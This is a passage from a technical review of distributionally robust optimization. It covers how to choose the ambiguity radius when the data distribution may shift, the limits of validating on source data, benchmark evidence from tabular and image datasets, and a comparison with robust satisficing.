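Slack in the distance can understate the protection for a particular decision. The firm with ten goods and 1,000 observations needs a coverage radius of at least 0.82. A ball of that size barely reaches the source distribution, so it may have almost no slack. But only the error in the mean prices matters to the firm, and it is typically about 0.06. If the ball places no limits on prices, the certificate therefore holds for shifts of up to about 0.76 in the mean vector, equivalent to a fall of 0.24 in every price.

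### Whether losing this protection matters

Suppose the single-good firm with 100 observations replaces its coverage radius of 0.27 with a validated radius of zero. Its expected excess cost drops from 0.042 to 0.005 without a shift, but rises from 0.013 to 0.085 when the shift is a fall of 0.4. A firm that had relied on the larger radius for both purposes would see its validation scores improve, with no sign of the protection it had given up.

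Whether this is a good exchange depends on what the firm expects. The formula for the excess cost implies that a radius r does better on average than a radius of zero only if the expected fall is more than r/2. If the mean price will either stay at 1 or fall to 0.6, the coverage radius has a lower average cost than a radius of zero when the probability of a fall is above 34%. The best radius equals the expected fall. If the probability of a fall is 10%, the best radius is 0.04, and the coverage radius is far too large even after allowing for the shift.

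The loss can be real, but the coverage radius is hard to defend as a way of preventing it. The amount of protection depends on the sample size, the chosen reliability and the looseness of the concentration inequality, none of which is related to how far prices may fall. Suppose two firms will sell the same good in the same market next year, but one has 100 past prices and the other has 10,000. Their radii would be 0.27 and 0.027, so the firm with more data would be less protected against the same change in prices.

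Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, treat the two purposes separately. For an unknown shift, the radius may depend on the decision-maker's attitude to risk as well as the sample size. Some theorists therefore keep the ambiguity set fixed and study how close the robust decision based on data comes to the one based on the true source distribution. This removes the conflict with growing samples, but someone still has to choose the set.

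### A bound on the target cost

Li and colleagues show how the radius enters an upper bound on the cost under a given target. They assume that the outcomes and costs are bounded and that no cost function has a slope above L in the outcome. Let D be the Wasserstein distance between source and target. Then, with high probability and for every target at once, the excess target cost of the robust decision is at most

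L × max(D − r, 0) + Λ(r) + (J_S − J_T) + statistical error.

The four terms have different causes:

- **Uncovered shift.** L × max(D − r, 0) limits the extra cost from the part of the shift that lies beyond the ball around the source. It falls as r grows and reaches zero at r = D.
- **Penalty for robustness.** Λ(r) is the worst expected cost of the source-optimal decision over that ball, minus its expected cost under the source. It is zero at r = 0 and never falls as r grows.
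- **Environment gap.** J_S and J_T are the lowest attainable costs under the source and the target. Their difference does not depend on the method and can be negative.
- **Statistical error.** This term falls as 1/√N. It depends on the range of the costs, the richness of the set of decisions and the required confidence, but not on the radius.

The bound follows from comparing the robust decision with the source-optimal one. The robust decision's target cost is at most its worst-case cost over the ball around the source, plus L times the distance from that ball to the target. Up to sampling error, this worst-case cost is no higher than the source-optimal decision's, because the robust decision minimizes the worst case over a nearly identical ball around the data. The source-optimal decision's worst-case cost is J_S + Λ(r). Subtracting J_T gives the bound.

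At r = 0, the first two terms reduce to LD, which is the bound for empirical optimization. Validation on source data implicitly sets D to zero, and a positive radius can then only increase the bound. Earlier bounds on the out-of-sample cost or on the worst case over the ball also get worse as the radius grows. Because Li and colleagues include D, their bound can show a benefit from a larger radius. However, D is not a property of the source distribution, so the benefit cannot be estimated from source data.

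For the single-good firm with ample data, L is 2 because the maximum output is 2, and Λ(r) = r because the source-optimal output is 1. After a fall of 0.4, the environment gap is −0.5 − (−0.18) = −0.32. The bound then falls from 0.48 at r = 0 to 0.08 at r = 0.4 and rises beyond that. The actual excess cost is 0.08 at r = 0 and 0 at r = 0.4, so the bound is loose but is lowest at the radius where the excess cost is zero.

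After a rise of 0.4, the bound is lowest at the wrong radius. The distance D is the same, and only the environment gap changes, to 0.48. The bound falls from 1.28 at r = 0 to 0.88 at r = 0.4, while the actual excess cost rises from 0.08 to 0.32. The bound depends on the size of the shift but not its direction, so a radius that minimizes the bound need not minimize the cost.

### A radius that changes only the bound

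Li and colleagues also give an example in which the source outcome z is always 1. The decision x lies between 0 and 1, and its cost is |1 − xz|. The best decision for the source is x = 1, which costs nothing. Since the slope of the cost in z is x, the worst expected cost over a ball of radius r is

(1 − x) + rx = 1 − (1 − r)x.

For any radius below 1, this is lowest at x = 1, the same decision as under empirical optimization. For any radius above 1, the robust decision is x = 0, which has a loss of 1 whatever the outcome.

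If the target outcome is always 2, the best decision is x = 0.5, again with a cost of 0. Every radius other than 1 gives a cost of 1, even though the ball contains the target when the radius is above 1. In the bound, raising the radius from 0 to 0.5 reduces the term for the uncovered shift from 1 to 0.5 and increases the penalty from 0 to 0.5. Their sum remains 1, and the decision does not change.

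The two terms cancel because the source-optimal decision has the steepest possible slope, so Λ(r) = Lr. In the production example, that decision has slope 1 and the steepest possible slope is 2, so the bound can improve.

The point-mass example limits the case against validation, because the validated radius of zero does no worse there than 0.5 or 0.9. Robust satisficing can do better. It accepts a specified loss on the data, then minimizes the rate at which the loss can grow as the distribution moves away from the data. With an accepted loss of 0.5, it chooses x = 0.5, which is optimal if the outcome becomes 2. But the right loss to accept also depends on the target distribution.

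### Data that already mix conditions

Real datasets often cover several years, regions or types of customer, so they may already contain shifts. Ordinary cross-validation does not detect these shifts because it assigns observations to folds at random. Suppose the firm has equally many prices from three years, with means of 0.6, 1.0 and 1.4. Each fold then contains about the same mixture of years, so the training and validation data have nearly the same mean, and the selected radius remains close to zero.

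The firm can instead hold out one year at a time. If we ignore sampling error, the means of the two training years exceed the mean of the held-out year by 0.6, 0 and −0.6. The selected radius depends on how the firm combines the three results:

- Minimizing the average cost gives a radius of 0, because the rise and the fall offset each other.
- Averaging the best radius in each fold gives 0.2, because the rise counts as zero.
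- Minimizing the highest cost in any fold gives 0.6, because the year with the lowest prices determines the result.

Holding out years gives the firm evidence about the size of past shifts, but not about which of these rules to use or whether next year's shift will resemble the earlier ones.

Zaveri (2026, *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*) tested a similar approach on image classifiers, tuning ordinary training settings such as learning rates and dropout rather than a radius. The image collections contained several domains, such as different camera locations, and one domain at a time served as the target. A selection rule first kept the 16 of 64 candidate settings that did best on pooled source data. It then scored each of these by its average accuracy on withheld source domains minus the standard deviation across them, and chose the one with the highest score.

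Zaveri developed the rule on two collections, fixed it and then tested it on 14 target domains from two others. Compared with pooled validation, it raised accuracy by an average of 0.1 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.7 to 1.0. It did better on five targets and worse on nine, with differences ranging from a gain of 2.7 points to a loss of 4.3. The interval is too wide to rule out a modest benefit. The rule always chose settings that did at least as well as the pooled choice on the rule's own measure of robustness across source domains, but this did not reliably carry over to new domains.

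In an earlier experiment on two other datasets, Zaveri used a score that gave extra weight to the worst withheld domain. On product reviews, this score reduced target accuracy by 0.34 points, with an interval that excluded zero. On images, the difference of −0.12 points was inconclusive. The score required three training runs for each candidate, compared with one for pooled validation, so a lack of computation does not explain the result.

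Training can also minimize the highest average loss among the groups. Zhao points out that this protects only the groups in the data. Even among those, a broad group's average can hide failures within it, and the estimated loss for a small group may be mostly noise. For the firm, the method would account for a repeat of the year with a mean of 0.6, but not for a mean of 0.3.

An unusual year may also be a recording error. Blanchet, Li and colleagues contrast distributionally robust optimization, which prepares for changes after the decision, with robust statistics, which corrects for contamination that entered the data before the decision. The firm would raise its estimate of the mean to 1.2 if it discarded the low-price year as an error, but would lower its output to 0.6 if it treated the year as a warning. The choice depends on how the low prices arose, and the firm may need evidence other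 than the prices to find out.

### Preparing for the wrong change

A larger radius protects against the changes that would raise the decision's cost most, which may not be the ones that occur. If the firm uses r = 0.3 to guard against a fall in price and the mean price instead rises to 1.4, its excess cost is 0.25, almost three times the 0.085 at a radius of zero. Its expected profit is 0.73, still higher than before the rise, but it would have been 0.895 at a radius of zero. If rises and falls of the same size are equally likely, a radius of zero has the lowest average cost, however large the shifts are.

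When several quantities are uncertain, the robust decision can protect against a shift in the wrong one. Li and colleagues simulate a newsvendor with two products, each with a mean demand of 50. A missing unit costs 3 for product 1 and 5 for product 2, and a surplus unit of either costs 1. Total capacity is 105. They restrict the ball to normal distributions with a fixed covariance because an unrestricted Wasserstein ball would not change the orders.

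As the radius grows, the robust decision orders more of product 2, whose shortages are more expensive. Because capacity is limited, this can leave less room for product 1. Li and colleagues drew 500 random directions for the shift and set the radius to the shift's exact size. The robust decision tended to have a lower target cost than empirical optimization, and its advantage grew with the shift, but it did worse in some directions. The savings when demand for product 2 rose were larger than the losses when the extra stock was of the wrong product.

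When demand rose mainly for product 1, small radii kept the cost close to that of empirical optimization, and sometimes slightly below it. Radii far larger than the true shift made the decision progressively worse. So the objection is sound, and a large radius is not a safe default. But validation on source data does not solve this problem, because those data contain no information about which product's demand will rise.

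### When nothing is known about the shift

*Robust Generalization despite Distribution Shift via Minimum Discriminating Information* (Sutter, Krause and Kuhn, 2021) calls learning from training data under an arbitrary unknown shift "in general … hopeless", so it may be unfair to criticize validation for failing to handle one. Validation is still a reasonable way to reduce the out-of-sample cost. But it would be a mistake to treat the selected radius as protection against shifts, or a good validation score as evidence that the decision needs no such protection.

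Decision-makers often know something about what may change. Sutter and colleagues give the example of a producer of a perishable good who expects demand to fall by at least a certain percentage in a recession. This information is absent from the historical demand data, but it rules out many targets. Long and colleagues likewise need a limit on the distance between source and target to give a guarantee under a shift. They propose taking the limit from prior knowledge or additional validation data, or varying it to see how much caution each level of protection requires.

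Even if the firm knows how far the mean can shift, the best radius depends on whether it wants to maximize its worst-case expected profit or minimize its largest possible shortfall from the best attainable profit. Suppose it has ample data and knows that the target mean will lie between 0.6 and 1.4. A radius of 0.4 leads to an output of 0.6 and an expected profit of at least 0.18, the highest minimum possible across this range. A radius of zero leads to an output of 1 and guarantees only 0.10, but its expected profit is never more than 0.08 below the best attainable, compared with up to 0.32 for a radius of 0.4.

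The firm should choose a radius of 0.4 if a low profit would be hard to survive, and zero if it mainly wants to avoid missing a much better decision. For this reason, Blanchet and colleagues' 2024 review describes choosing the ambiguity set for an unknown shift as "not purely a statistical problem".

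## What experiments under distribution shift show

Several research groups have trained robust methods on one distribution and tested them on another. In the most informative experiments, the researchers chose the settings twice, once with source data and once with target data. The difference between the two results measures how much performance they lost by validating on source data.

### Natural shifts in tabular data

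*Rethinking distribution shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared 45 methods on eight tabular datasets, using 172 pairs of source and target distributions and 90,000 configurations. Robust methods did no better than ordinary ones. The type of model and how its settings were chosen mattered more than the ambiguity set or its radius.

*On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents an earlier version of this benchmark, with 22 methods and five datasets from the US census and traffic records. In one task, a model trained on Californian data predicts whether people in Puerto Rico earn at least $50,000 a year. Other tasks concern health insurance, changes of address, the severity of accidents and the length of taxi rides.

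A model can lose accuracy in a new place because of covariate shift, for example if the target population is older, or because of concept shift, a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes. Under concept shift, people with the same recorded characteristics have different incomes in the two places. To separate the two, Liu, Wang and colleagues construct a shared distribution of inputs, which gives most weight to inputs that are common in both places. They then split the change in average loss into three steps:

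1. moving from the source inputs to the shared inputs while keeping the source relation (covariate shift);
2. switching from the source relation to the target relation on the shared inputs (concept shift);
3. moving from the shared inputs to the target inputs while keeping the target relation (covariate shift).

In 169 source-target pairs, accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points. In 87% of these pairs, concept shift accounted for over half of the fall, probably because tabular data leave out variables that affect the outcome and differ between places.

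The robust methods in the 2023 benchmark included methods using chi-square balls, methods that minimize the average of the worst losses, and group distributionally robust optimization, which gives more weight to groups with larger errors. The researchers tried 200 configurations of each method for each source-target pair and kept the one that did best on held-out source data. With this rule, the robust methods were competitive in three of seven selected settings and fell behind in the other four. Tree ensembles were competitive in six of the seven, but the robust methods all used neural networks, so comparing a robust network with an ordinary tree ensemble mixes the effect of robustness with the effect of the model type.

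For the shift from California to Puerto Rico, Liu, Wang and colleagues also compared four ways of choosing the configuration. Three used Californian data and selected for the highest average accuracy, the smallest difference between subgroups or the highest accuracy in the worst subgroup. These three gave similar accuracy in Puerto Rico. The fourth used held-out data from Puerto Rico and substantially improved both the robust methods and the tree ensembles. The candidates therefore included better configurations for Puerto Rico, but validation on Californian data did not select them.

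This comparison covers only one pair of places, and choosing a configuration changed the network's other settings as well as its robustness parameter. Tree ensembles, which have no radius, also improved. The result therefore shows that target data help in choosing a model, but not how much of the improvement came from a better radius.

Namkoong's talk *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts* presents a later analysis of 10,000 robust models, which treats the distance, the radius, the type of model and the validation rule as separate factors. The type of model had the largest effect on target performance. The effect of the ambiguity set differed between the income and insurance tasks. Robust methods were unreliable even when judged by accuracy in the worst target state, the kind of result they are supposed to improve.

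### Gains that were there before the shift

When a robust method performs better on shifted data, the shift may have little to do with it. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Nonparametric Regression* (2025) compares a Wasserstein method with empirical optimization as the probability of a shift rises from 0 to 0.25. The table gives the average errors under quadratic loss.

| Test set | Shift probability | Empirical optimization | Wasserstein method | Reported improvement |
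|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0 | 1.088 | 0.973 | 9.7% |
| Standard | 0.25 | 1.290 | 1.217 | 4.8% |
| Perturbed | 0 | 1.099 | 0.982 | 10.1% |
| Perturbed | 0.25 | 1.555 | 1.377 | 10.7% |

The robust method has an advantage of about 10% without any shift. As shifts become more likely, this advantage halves on the standard test set but stays about the same in percentage terms on the perturbed set. The absolute difference on the perturbed set grows from 0.12 to 0.18, so the method may give some extra protection there. Most of the benefit looks like ordinary regularization, which in-distribution validation can detect.

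Financial data provide a less controlled test, because the market may change between the validation and test periods. *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) trains a model to predict both asset returns and a suitable radius. It selects the model's settings on a validation window, using a score that combines average loss, tail loss, calibration and the size of the radius. In the later test period, the resulting portfolios did much better than an equal-weight portfolio, a portfolio based on forecasts alone and a Wasserstein method based on historical returns.

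The comparison with a similar neural network that used a fixed radius was closer. The learned radius was much smaller on average and gave slightly better results in the worst month, but slightly lower returns. The selection score included the size of the radius, which may partly explain why the learned radius was smaller. The two portfolios performed so similarly that the test gives little reason to think predicting the radius made the investor safer.

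*Distributionally Robust Learning in Survival Analysis* (2025) studies models that predict the time until an event such as death. It takes its range of radii from a guarantee that bounds sampling error, then tests the models under shifts of varying size. Any protection against these shifts therefore comes from the guarantee giving larger radii than sampling error requires.

### Three selection rules for image classifiers

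Machine-learning researchers had already found that the rule for selecting a method's settings could determine which method appeared best. In domain generalization, a model learns from several domains, such as photographs and sketches of the same objects, and must classify images from a domain it has not seen. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) found that many papers in the field did not explain how they had chosen their settings, so the researchers might have used the test data to choose them.

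To make a fair comparison, they tested nine algorithms on seven image datasets. Each domain served in turn as the test domain, and each algorithm had 20 randomly drawn configurations. They repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total, and compared three selection rules:

- **Training-domain validation** holds out part of each training domain, pools these parts and picks the configuration with the highest accuracy on them.
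- **Leave-one-domain-out validation** withholds one training domain at a time and picks the configuration with the highest average accuracy on the withheld domains. The final model then trains on all of them.
- **Test-domain validation** picks the configuration with the highest accuracy on held-out data from the test domain. It serves only as a benchmark, because a user would not have these data.

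The table shows average accuracy in percent on the test domains. Group distributionally robust optimization here gives more weight to the training domains with larger errors.

| Selection rule | Empirical optimization | Group robust method | Best of the nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training domains | 67.0 | 65.5 | 67.2 |
| Leave one domain out | 63.8 | 61.8 | 64.7 |
| Test domain | 68.9 | 68.4 | 69.4 |

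When all algorithms were tuned by the same rule, none beat empirical optimization by more than one percentage point. Comparing algorithms tuned by different rules could easily have suggested a larger gain. The group robust method scored 1.4 points more than empirical optimization when it was tuned on the test domain and empirical optimization was tuned on the training domains, but 1.5 points less when both were tuned on the training domains.

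Empirical optimization with the training-domain rule also beat the best published results that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had found for four datasets, by 0.8 to 2.0 points. They attribute this to larger networks, varied training images and careful tuning, and accept that other algorithms might improve with the same techniques. Their results show that the earlier gains disappeared against a well-tuned baseline, but not that those gains came from tuning on test data.

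Tuning on the test domain raised the accuracy of the group robust method by 2.9 points and that of empirical optimization by 1.9. Much of the gain came from Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which the relation between images and labels differs between domains. Without that dataset, the gains are 1.8 and 1.2 points. The robust method gained somewhat more, but both methods had configurations that did better on the test domain and that source validation did not select.

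Leave-one-domain-out validation did worse than pooled validation, even though it imitates the test more closely. For empirical optimization, the loss was 3.2 points, of which Colored MNIST accounts for 2.5. A disadvantage of leaving one domain out is that the models being scored are trained on one fewer domain than the final model.

According to *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024), this testbed, called DomainBed, became the field's standard for choosing settings and running experiments. Choosing settings was also a problem in domain adaptation, where the learner usually has unlabeled target data. *Better Practices for Domain Adaptation* reports that researchers had been tuning their algorithms on the target test labels, which made progress look better than it was. In Zaveri's 2026 experiments, a selection rule based on withheld domains gave no clear gain over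 pooled validation, which suggests that choosing settings is still difficult.

### Average accuracy and the worst-off group

A validation score can also hide poor performance in a small part of the source population. Suppose a group makes up 5% of the data. A change that lowers its accuracy by 10 points and raises everyone else's by 1 point increases average accuracy by 0.45 points, so validation on average accuracy would select it. The group's errors matter more if it makes up a larger share of the target population.

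*Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) reports the mean and worst-group accuracy of many methods on five tabular datasets. The table shows averages over the datasets for three ordinary methods and three robust ones that do not use group labels.

| Method | Mean accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 72.1 | 44.7 |
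| XGBoost (tree ensemble) | 72.9 | 46.0 |
| CatBoost (tree ensemble) | 72.8 | 46.0 |
| Average of the worst losses | 69.1 | 45.6 |
| Chi-square ball | 70.0 | 47.8 |
| Relative-entropy ball | 69.0 | 43.2 |

Among these six, XGBoost has the highest mean, but the chi-square method does 1.8 points better for the worst-off group. The gap is larger on two of the datasets. The method with the highest mean trails the best worst-group accuracy by 3.7 points on taxi rides and 3.9 on credit defaults. On the other three, the same method is best by both measures. The relative-entropy method has the lowest average worst-group accuracy of the six, so a robust objective does not ensure that the worst-off group benefits.

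An analyst who knows the groups can choose settings by worst-group accuracy on held-out data. When Liu, Wang and colleagues tried this for the shift to Puerto Rico, target accuracy was about the same as when they selected by average accuracy. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) selects the radius by minority-group accuracy on unusual parts of the training data, held out to imitate a shift.

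### Whether source accuracy predicts target accuracy

The argument from identical source data shows that validation can fail, but not that it usually does. On many datasets, models that are more accurate on the source are also more accurate on the target. Researchers call this pattern "accuracy on the line" because the models lie close to a straight line when their target accuracy is plotted against their source accuracy. Where the pattern holds, an analyst can choose a good model for the target by validating on source data, without knowing anything about the shift.

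Validating on source data works best when models that are more accurate on the source are also more accurate on the target, and this pattern has considerable support. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) covers 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks in areas such as finance, education and healthcare, each with its own shift, and finds a linear relation between source and target accuracy across models. In DomainBed, techniques that usually improve accuracy within a domain also worked well on new domains. The tree ensembles in the 2023 census and traffic benchmark lost as much accuracy under shift as other models, so they probably did well on the target because they had fitted the source better.

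*When Shift Happens* (2026) notes that empirical optimization can match or outperform the leading methods for shifted data. It also notes that predictions on new distributions improve when models use all available inputs, including those that do not cause the outcome. The proposed explanation is hidden confounding, where an unrecorded variable affects both the inputs and the outcome.

However, the strength of the relation varies greatly. The next table covers eight source-target pairs from the 2023 benchmark. Each R² is the share of the variation in target accuracy that a linear fit on source accuracy explains, across 22 algorithms with 200 configurations each. The accuracy losses are for the best XGBoost model.

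| Task and shift | Accuracy lost (points) | Share due to concept shift | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, younger to older people | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |
| Insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Taxi rides, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Income, California to South Dakota | 9.9 | 65% | 0.50 |
| Insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Change of address, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
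| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |

Source accuracy predicts target accuracy well in the two cases where covariate shift dominates, one of which the researchers created by resampling age groups. It is a weaker predictor under concept shift and almost useless for accidents in Oregon. But the share of concept shift does not determine the result, since the taxi task has the highest share and a moderate R². A high R² also does not mean that a model will transfer well, since source accuracy can predict which model is best for older people even though every model loses accuracy on that group.

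These correlations also cannot show whether source validation correctly ranks the radii of a single method, because they pool different algorithms and many settings. A strong relation across models can coexist with the opposite relation across radii. For example, suppose the single-good firm has ample data and can choose among five forecasting methods, whose errors add 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 to its expected cost under both the source and the target. It combines each method with radii of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and the mean price then falls by 0.4.

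Across the 25 combinations, the correlation between source cost and target cost is 0.99. For any one forecasting method, the correlation across radii is −0.84, because each increase in the radius raises the source cost and lowers the target cost. Source validation therefore selects the best forecasting method and the worst radius. If the mean price rose by 0.4 instead, both costs would increase with the radius, and validation would also select the best radius.

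The experiments offer only indirect evidence on this point. TableShift finds that robust methods can narrow the gap between source and target accuracy while lowering source accuracy. But a model whose accuracy falls from 74% to 69% has a smaller gap than one that falls from 80% to 70%, and is still less accurate on the target. In the 2023 benchmark, target accuracy varied widely among configurations of the robust methods, but the configurations differed in network settings as well as robustness parameters. A direct test would change only the radius and measure both source and target accuracy.

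### A wrong radius or a wrong ambiguity set

A robust method can fail because its radius is badly chosen or because its ambiguity set covers the wrong kind of shift. Tuning the radius on target data helps distinguish these failures. If some radius works well on the target, the selection rule caused the failure. If even the best radius does no better than empirical optimization, something other than the radius must be the cause, perhaps the shape of the set.

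Li and colleagues give a fairly clean example of a badly chosen radius. Ten stores order stock before they know demand, and can later move goods between stores or place emergency orders at 30 per unit. Average demand is 20 units per store in the source and rises in the target by an amount that corresponds to about 1.3 units per store if spread evenly. The researchers set the radius from an assumed size of the shift, which they varied from too small to too large.

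When the assumed shift was smaller than the true one, the robust decision generally cost less than empirical optimization because it kept more stock. When the assumed shift was too large and early orders cost only 5 per unit, the robust decision cost substantially more. Stock was already high enough to eliminate nearly all transfers and emergency orders, so adding more saved almost nothing. With early orders at 20 per unit, the robust decision kept less stock and this disadvantage shrank. In all these cases the ambiguity set protected against the right kind of change, and performance depended on the set's size. In the two-product newsvendor simulation, by contrast, the set could protect against a rise in demand for the wrong product, and a very large radius made this worse.

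On DomainNet, one of the seven datasets in DomainBed, the group robust method reached 33.7% accuracy with training-domain validation and 34.0% with test-domain validation, compared with 41.2% and 41.6% for empirical optimization. Selecting on the test domain did not narrow the gap, so the selection rule cannot explain it. The cause may be the weights the method gives to the training domains or the way it trains the network.

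A more general weakness of worst-case reweighting is that the examples with the highest losses may not resemble any future population. Setlur, Dennis and colleagues warn in *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* that methods focused on the worst losses can put weight on a contrived set of points that corresponds to no meaningful group. *DORO* (2021) finds that outliers make robust training less accurate and less stable, because they tend to have high losses and so receive large weights. Increasing the robustness makes this problem worse. If 2% of the labels are wrong and those examples have the highest losses, they receive a fifth of the weight in a method that minimizes the average of the worst 10% of losses, and two-fifths if it uses the worst 5%.

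Namkoong and colleagues found that the worst-case distributions did not match the real target states. For the insurance task, they trained tree ensembles on the worst-case distribution from a relative-entropy ball. Accuracy improved in the worst of the 50 target states, but overall target accuracy fell considerably. They also tried sets that allow only selected variables to shift, and performance varied a great deal depending on which variables they selected.

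*Distributionally Robust Optimization via Diffusion Ambiguity Modeling* (2025) compares ambiguity sets on shifted test data. A Wasserstein method improved on ordinary training by 24.0% and a relative-entropy method by 36.1%. A set built with a diffusion model, which learns to generate realistic data, did better than both. Ordinary training on data from the diffusion model, with no worst-case optimization, also beat the relative-entropy method. Realistic examples of possible changes therefore helped more here than worst-case reweighting of the original data. The paper suggests that the Wasserstein method optimized for overly extreme distributions, though approximations in solving the robust problem may also have hurt its performance.

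*Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (2025) likewise argues for building the set around the covariate and concept shifts the modeler expects, rather than using a general-purpose ball. This requires knowledge of the application, and changing the radius of a standard ball cannot replace that knowledge.

Sometimes a model does poorly under distribution shift because it lacks a variable. Liu, Wang and colleagues noticed that the model trained in California did poorly for educated Puerto Ricans in business, legal and teaching jobs, where language may affect income. When they added each person's English proficiency from the census records, accuracy rose from 71.4% to 79.7% in Puerto Rico but only from 81.7% to 81.8% in California. An analyst with only the Californian validation score would have had almost no reason to include the variable. It also made no significant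 difference when the target was South Dakota, so its value depended on where the model would be used.

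## Choosing the radius from information about the shift

Liu, Wang and colleagues improved the Californian income model by using information about Puerto Rico that was not in the Californian data. A decision-maker can also use outside information to choose a radius. They may know how large the shift will be, how large earlier shifts were, some fact about the target distribution, or only how much loss would be acceptable.

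### A known shift size

When the decision-maker knows the distance D between source and target but not what will change, Li and colleagues set the radius equal to D. The ball around the source distribution then just reaches the target, so the term for uncovered shift in their bound on the target cost is zero. They add nothing to the radius for sampling error, which has its own term in the bound. The single-good firm needs no addition either, because after the mean price falls by s, its average excess cost is lowest at r = s for any sample size.

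D is usually an assumption. *Error-Controlled Borrowing from External Data Using Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) concerns clinical trials that supplement a trial's own patients with patients from earlier studies. For each arm of the trial, the radius is the largest distance allowed between the historical and current distributions. This distance is the sum of the difference in patients' characteristics and the difference in their outcomes. The analyst can then calculate the largest bias, upward or downward, that the historical data could introduce into the mean outcome.

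Even an exact value of D can lead to a bad decision, because a distance doesn't include the direction of a shift or whether the shift changes the best output. If the mean price rises by 0.4 instead of falling, a radius of 0.4 gives the firm four times the excess cost of empirical optimization.

### Robust satisficing

Li and colleagues compare this rule with robust satisficing, which Long, Sim and Zhou proposed in 2023. The decision-maker states an acceptable expected cost τ instead of a radius and solves

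minimize k over x and k ≥ 0, subject to E_Q[c(x, z)] ≤ τ + k × distance(Q, data) for every distribution Q.

The distance is zero at the empirical distribution, so the decision's cost on the data must be at most τ. Under other distributions, the cost may exceed τ by at most k times the distance. The smallest k for which this holds is the decision's fragility.

Take the single-good firm with ample data, a mean price of 1 and no limits on the price. A distribution at distance d can lower the mean price by d, which raises the cost of making x units by xd. The fragility is therefore x, and the firm chooses the smallest output whose cost on the data is at most τ. If τ is ε above the lowest attainable cost, and ε is at most 0.5, that output is

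x = 1 − √(2ε).

Accepting a loss of 0.045 gives an output of 0.7, the same as a radius of 0.3.

For a fair comparison, Li and colleagues derive r and τ from the same information. If they know only the size of the shift, they set τ to the worst expected cost of the empirical decision over the ball of radius D. If they know only the direction, they assume a size, which gives an anticipated target. They then set r to the distance to that target and τ to the cost of the empirical decision under it.

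For the firm, both calculations of τ give the same value when the mean price falls, because a uniform fall in price is the worst change at its distance. In the next table, the mean actually falls by 0.4. Under empirical optimization, the firm makes one unit and has an excess cost of 0.080.

| Assumed fall | Output, ball | Excess cost, ball | Output, satisficing | Excess cost, satisficing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
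| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.045 | 0.55 | 0.001 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.020 | 0.37 | 0.027 |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.122 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.020 | 0 | 0.180 |

When the firm assumes the right size, the ball gives the best output, and satisficing does worse than empirical optimization. Satisficing is better only if the assumed fall is below about 0.19, less than half the true one. The expected cost is flat near its minimum, so accepting a small loss ε allows a much larger change in output, √(2ε). This larger change helps when the assumed fall is far too small, but it is excessive when the assumption is right.

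The bounds that Li and colleagues prove also favor the ball when the size of the shift is known. Both methods then have the same penalty for robustness, up to sampling error. But the ball covers the whole shift, so its bound avoids the k × D term that remains in the bound for satisficing.

When the direction is known and the assumed size is too small, part of the shift lies outside the ball, and the bound multiplies that part by the steepest possible slope L. For satisficing, it multiplies the whole shift by the lower rate k. Satisficing has the smaller shift term if

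assumed size / true size ≤ 1 − k/L.

If k is half of L, for example, the assumed size must be at most half the true size. The ball's penalty is also at least as large as satisficing's, up to sampling error, because the ball guards against changes in directions that the decision-maker has ruled out. If the assumed size is at least the true size, the shift term favors the ball and the penalty favors satisficing, so the bounds do not show which method is better. Because the bounds are only upper limits, the method with the lower bound may still have the higher cost.

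In the two-product newsvendor simulation, Li and colleagues first gave both the ball and satisficing the exact size of the shift but not its direction. Across 500 random directions, the ball had lower target costs overall than satisficing at every shift size they tried. Satisficing also did worse overall than empirical optimization, and the gap widened as the shift grew.

They then fixed the true shift at 16 units, eight times the standard deviation of each product's demand, and revealed its direction. The assumed size ranged from about 5 to 64 units, or from a third of the true size to four times it. When demand rose mainly for product 2, whose shortages cost more, both methods could beat empirical optimization at the smallest assumed sizes, and satisficing could beat the ball. Above the true size, the ball did better than satisficing. When demand rose mainly for product 1, satisficing quickly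 got worse as the assumed size grew, while the ball got worse mainly at the largest sizes.

The capacity limit helps to explain this. Empirical optimization leaves less than 2 of the 105 units free, and once a robust decision uses these, each further unit of product 2 replaces a unit of product 1. If demand for product 1 has risen by 16, each replacement adds a shortage cost of 3 and a surplus cost of up to 1.

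The simulation with ten stores gave a more mixed result. When early orders cost 5 per unit, satisficing had a lower total cost than the ball if the assumed size was far too small. Early orders under satisficing rose steadily with the assumed size, while those under the ball soon leveled off at a high value.

The advantage of satisficing narrowed as early orders became more expensive, and when they cost 20 per unit, the ball could be cheaper if the assumed size was too large. If we ignore transfers between stores, ordering a unit early at 5 instead of in an emergency at 30 pays for itself when the chance of needing it is above one sixth. At 20, the chance must be above two thirds, so the ball adds stock more cautiously. The results were broadly similar when Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with a smaller true shift. When the methods were compared by the 95th percentile of total cost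 instead of the mean, satisficing was better for most assumed sizes at all three early-order prices.

### Shifts between earlier periods

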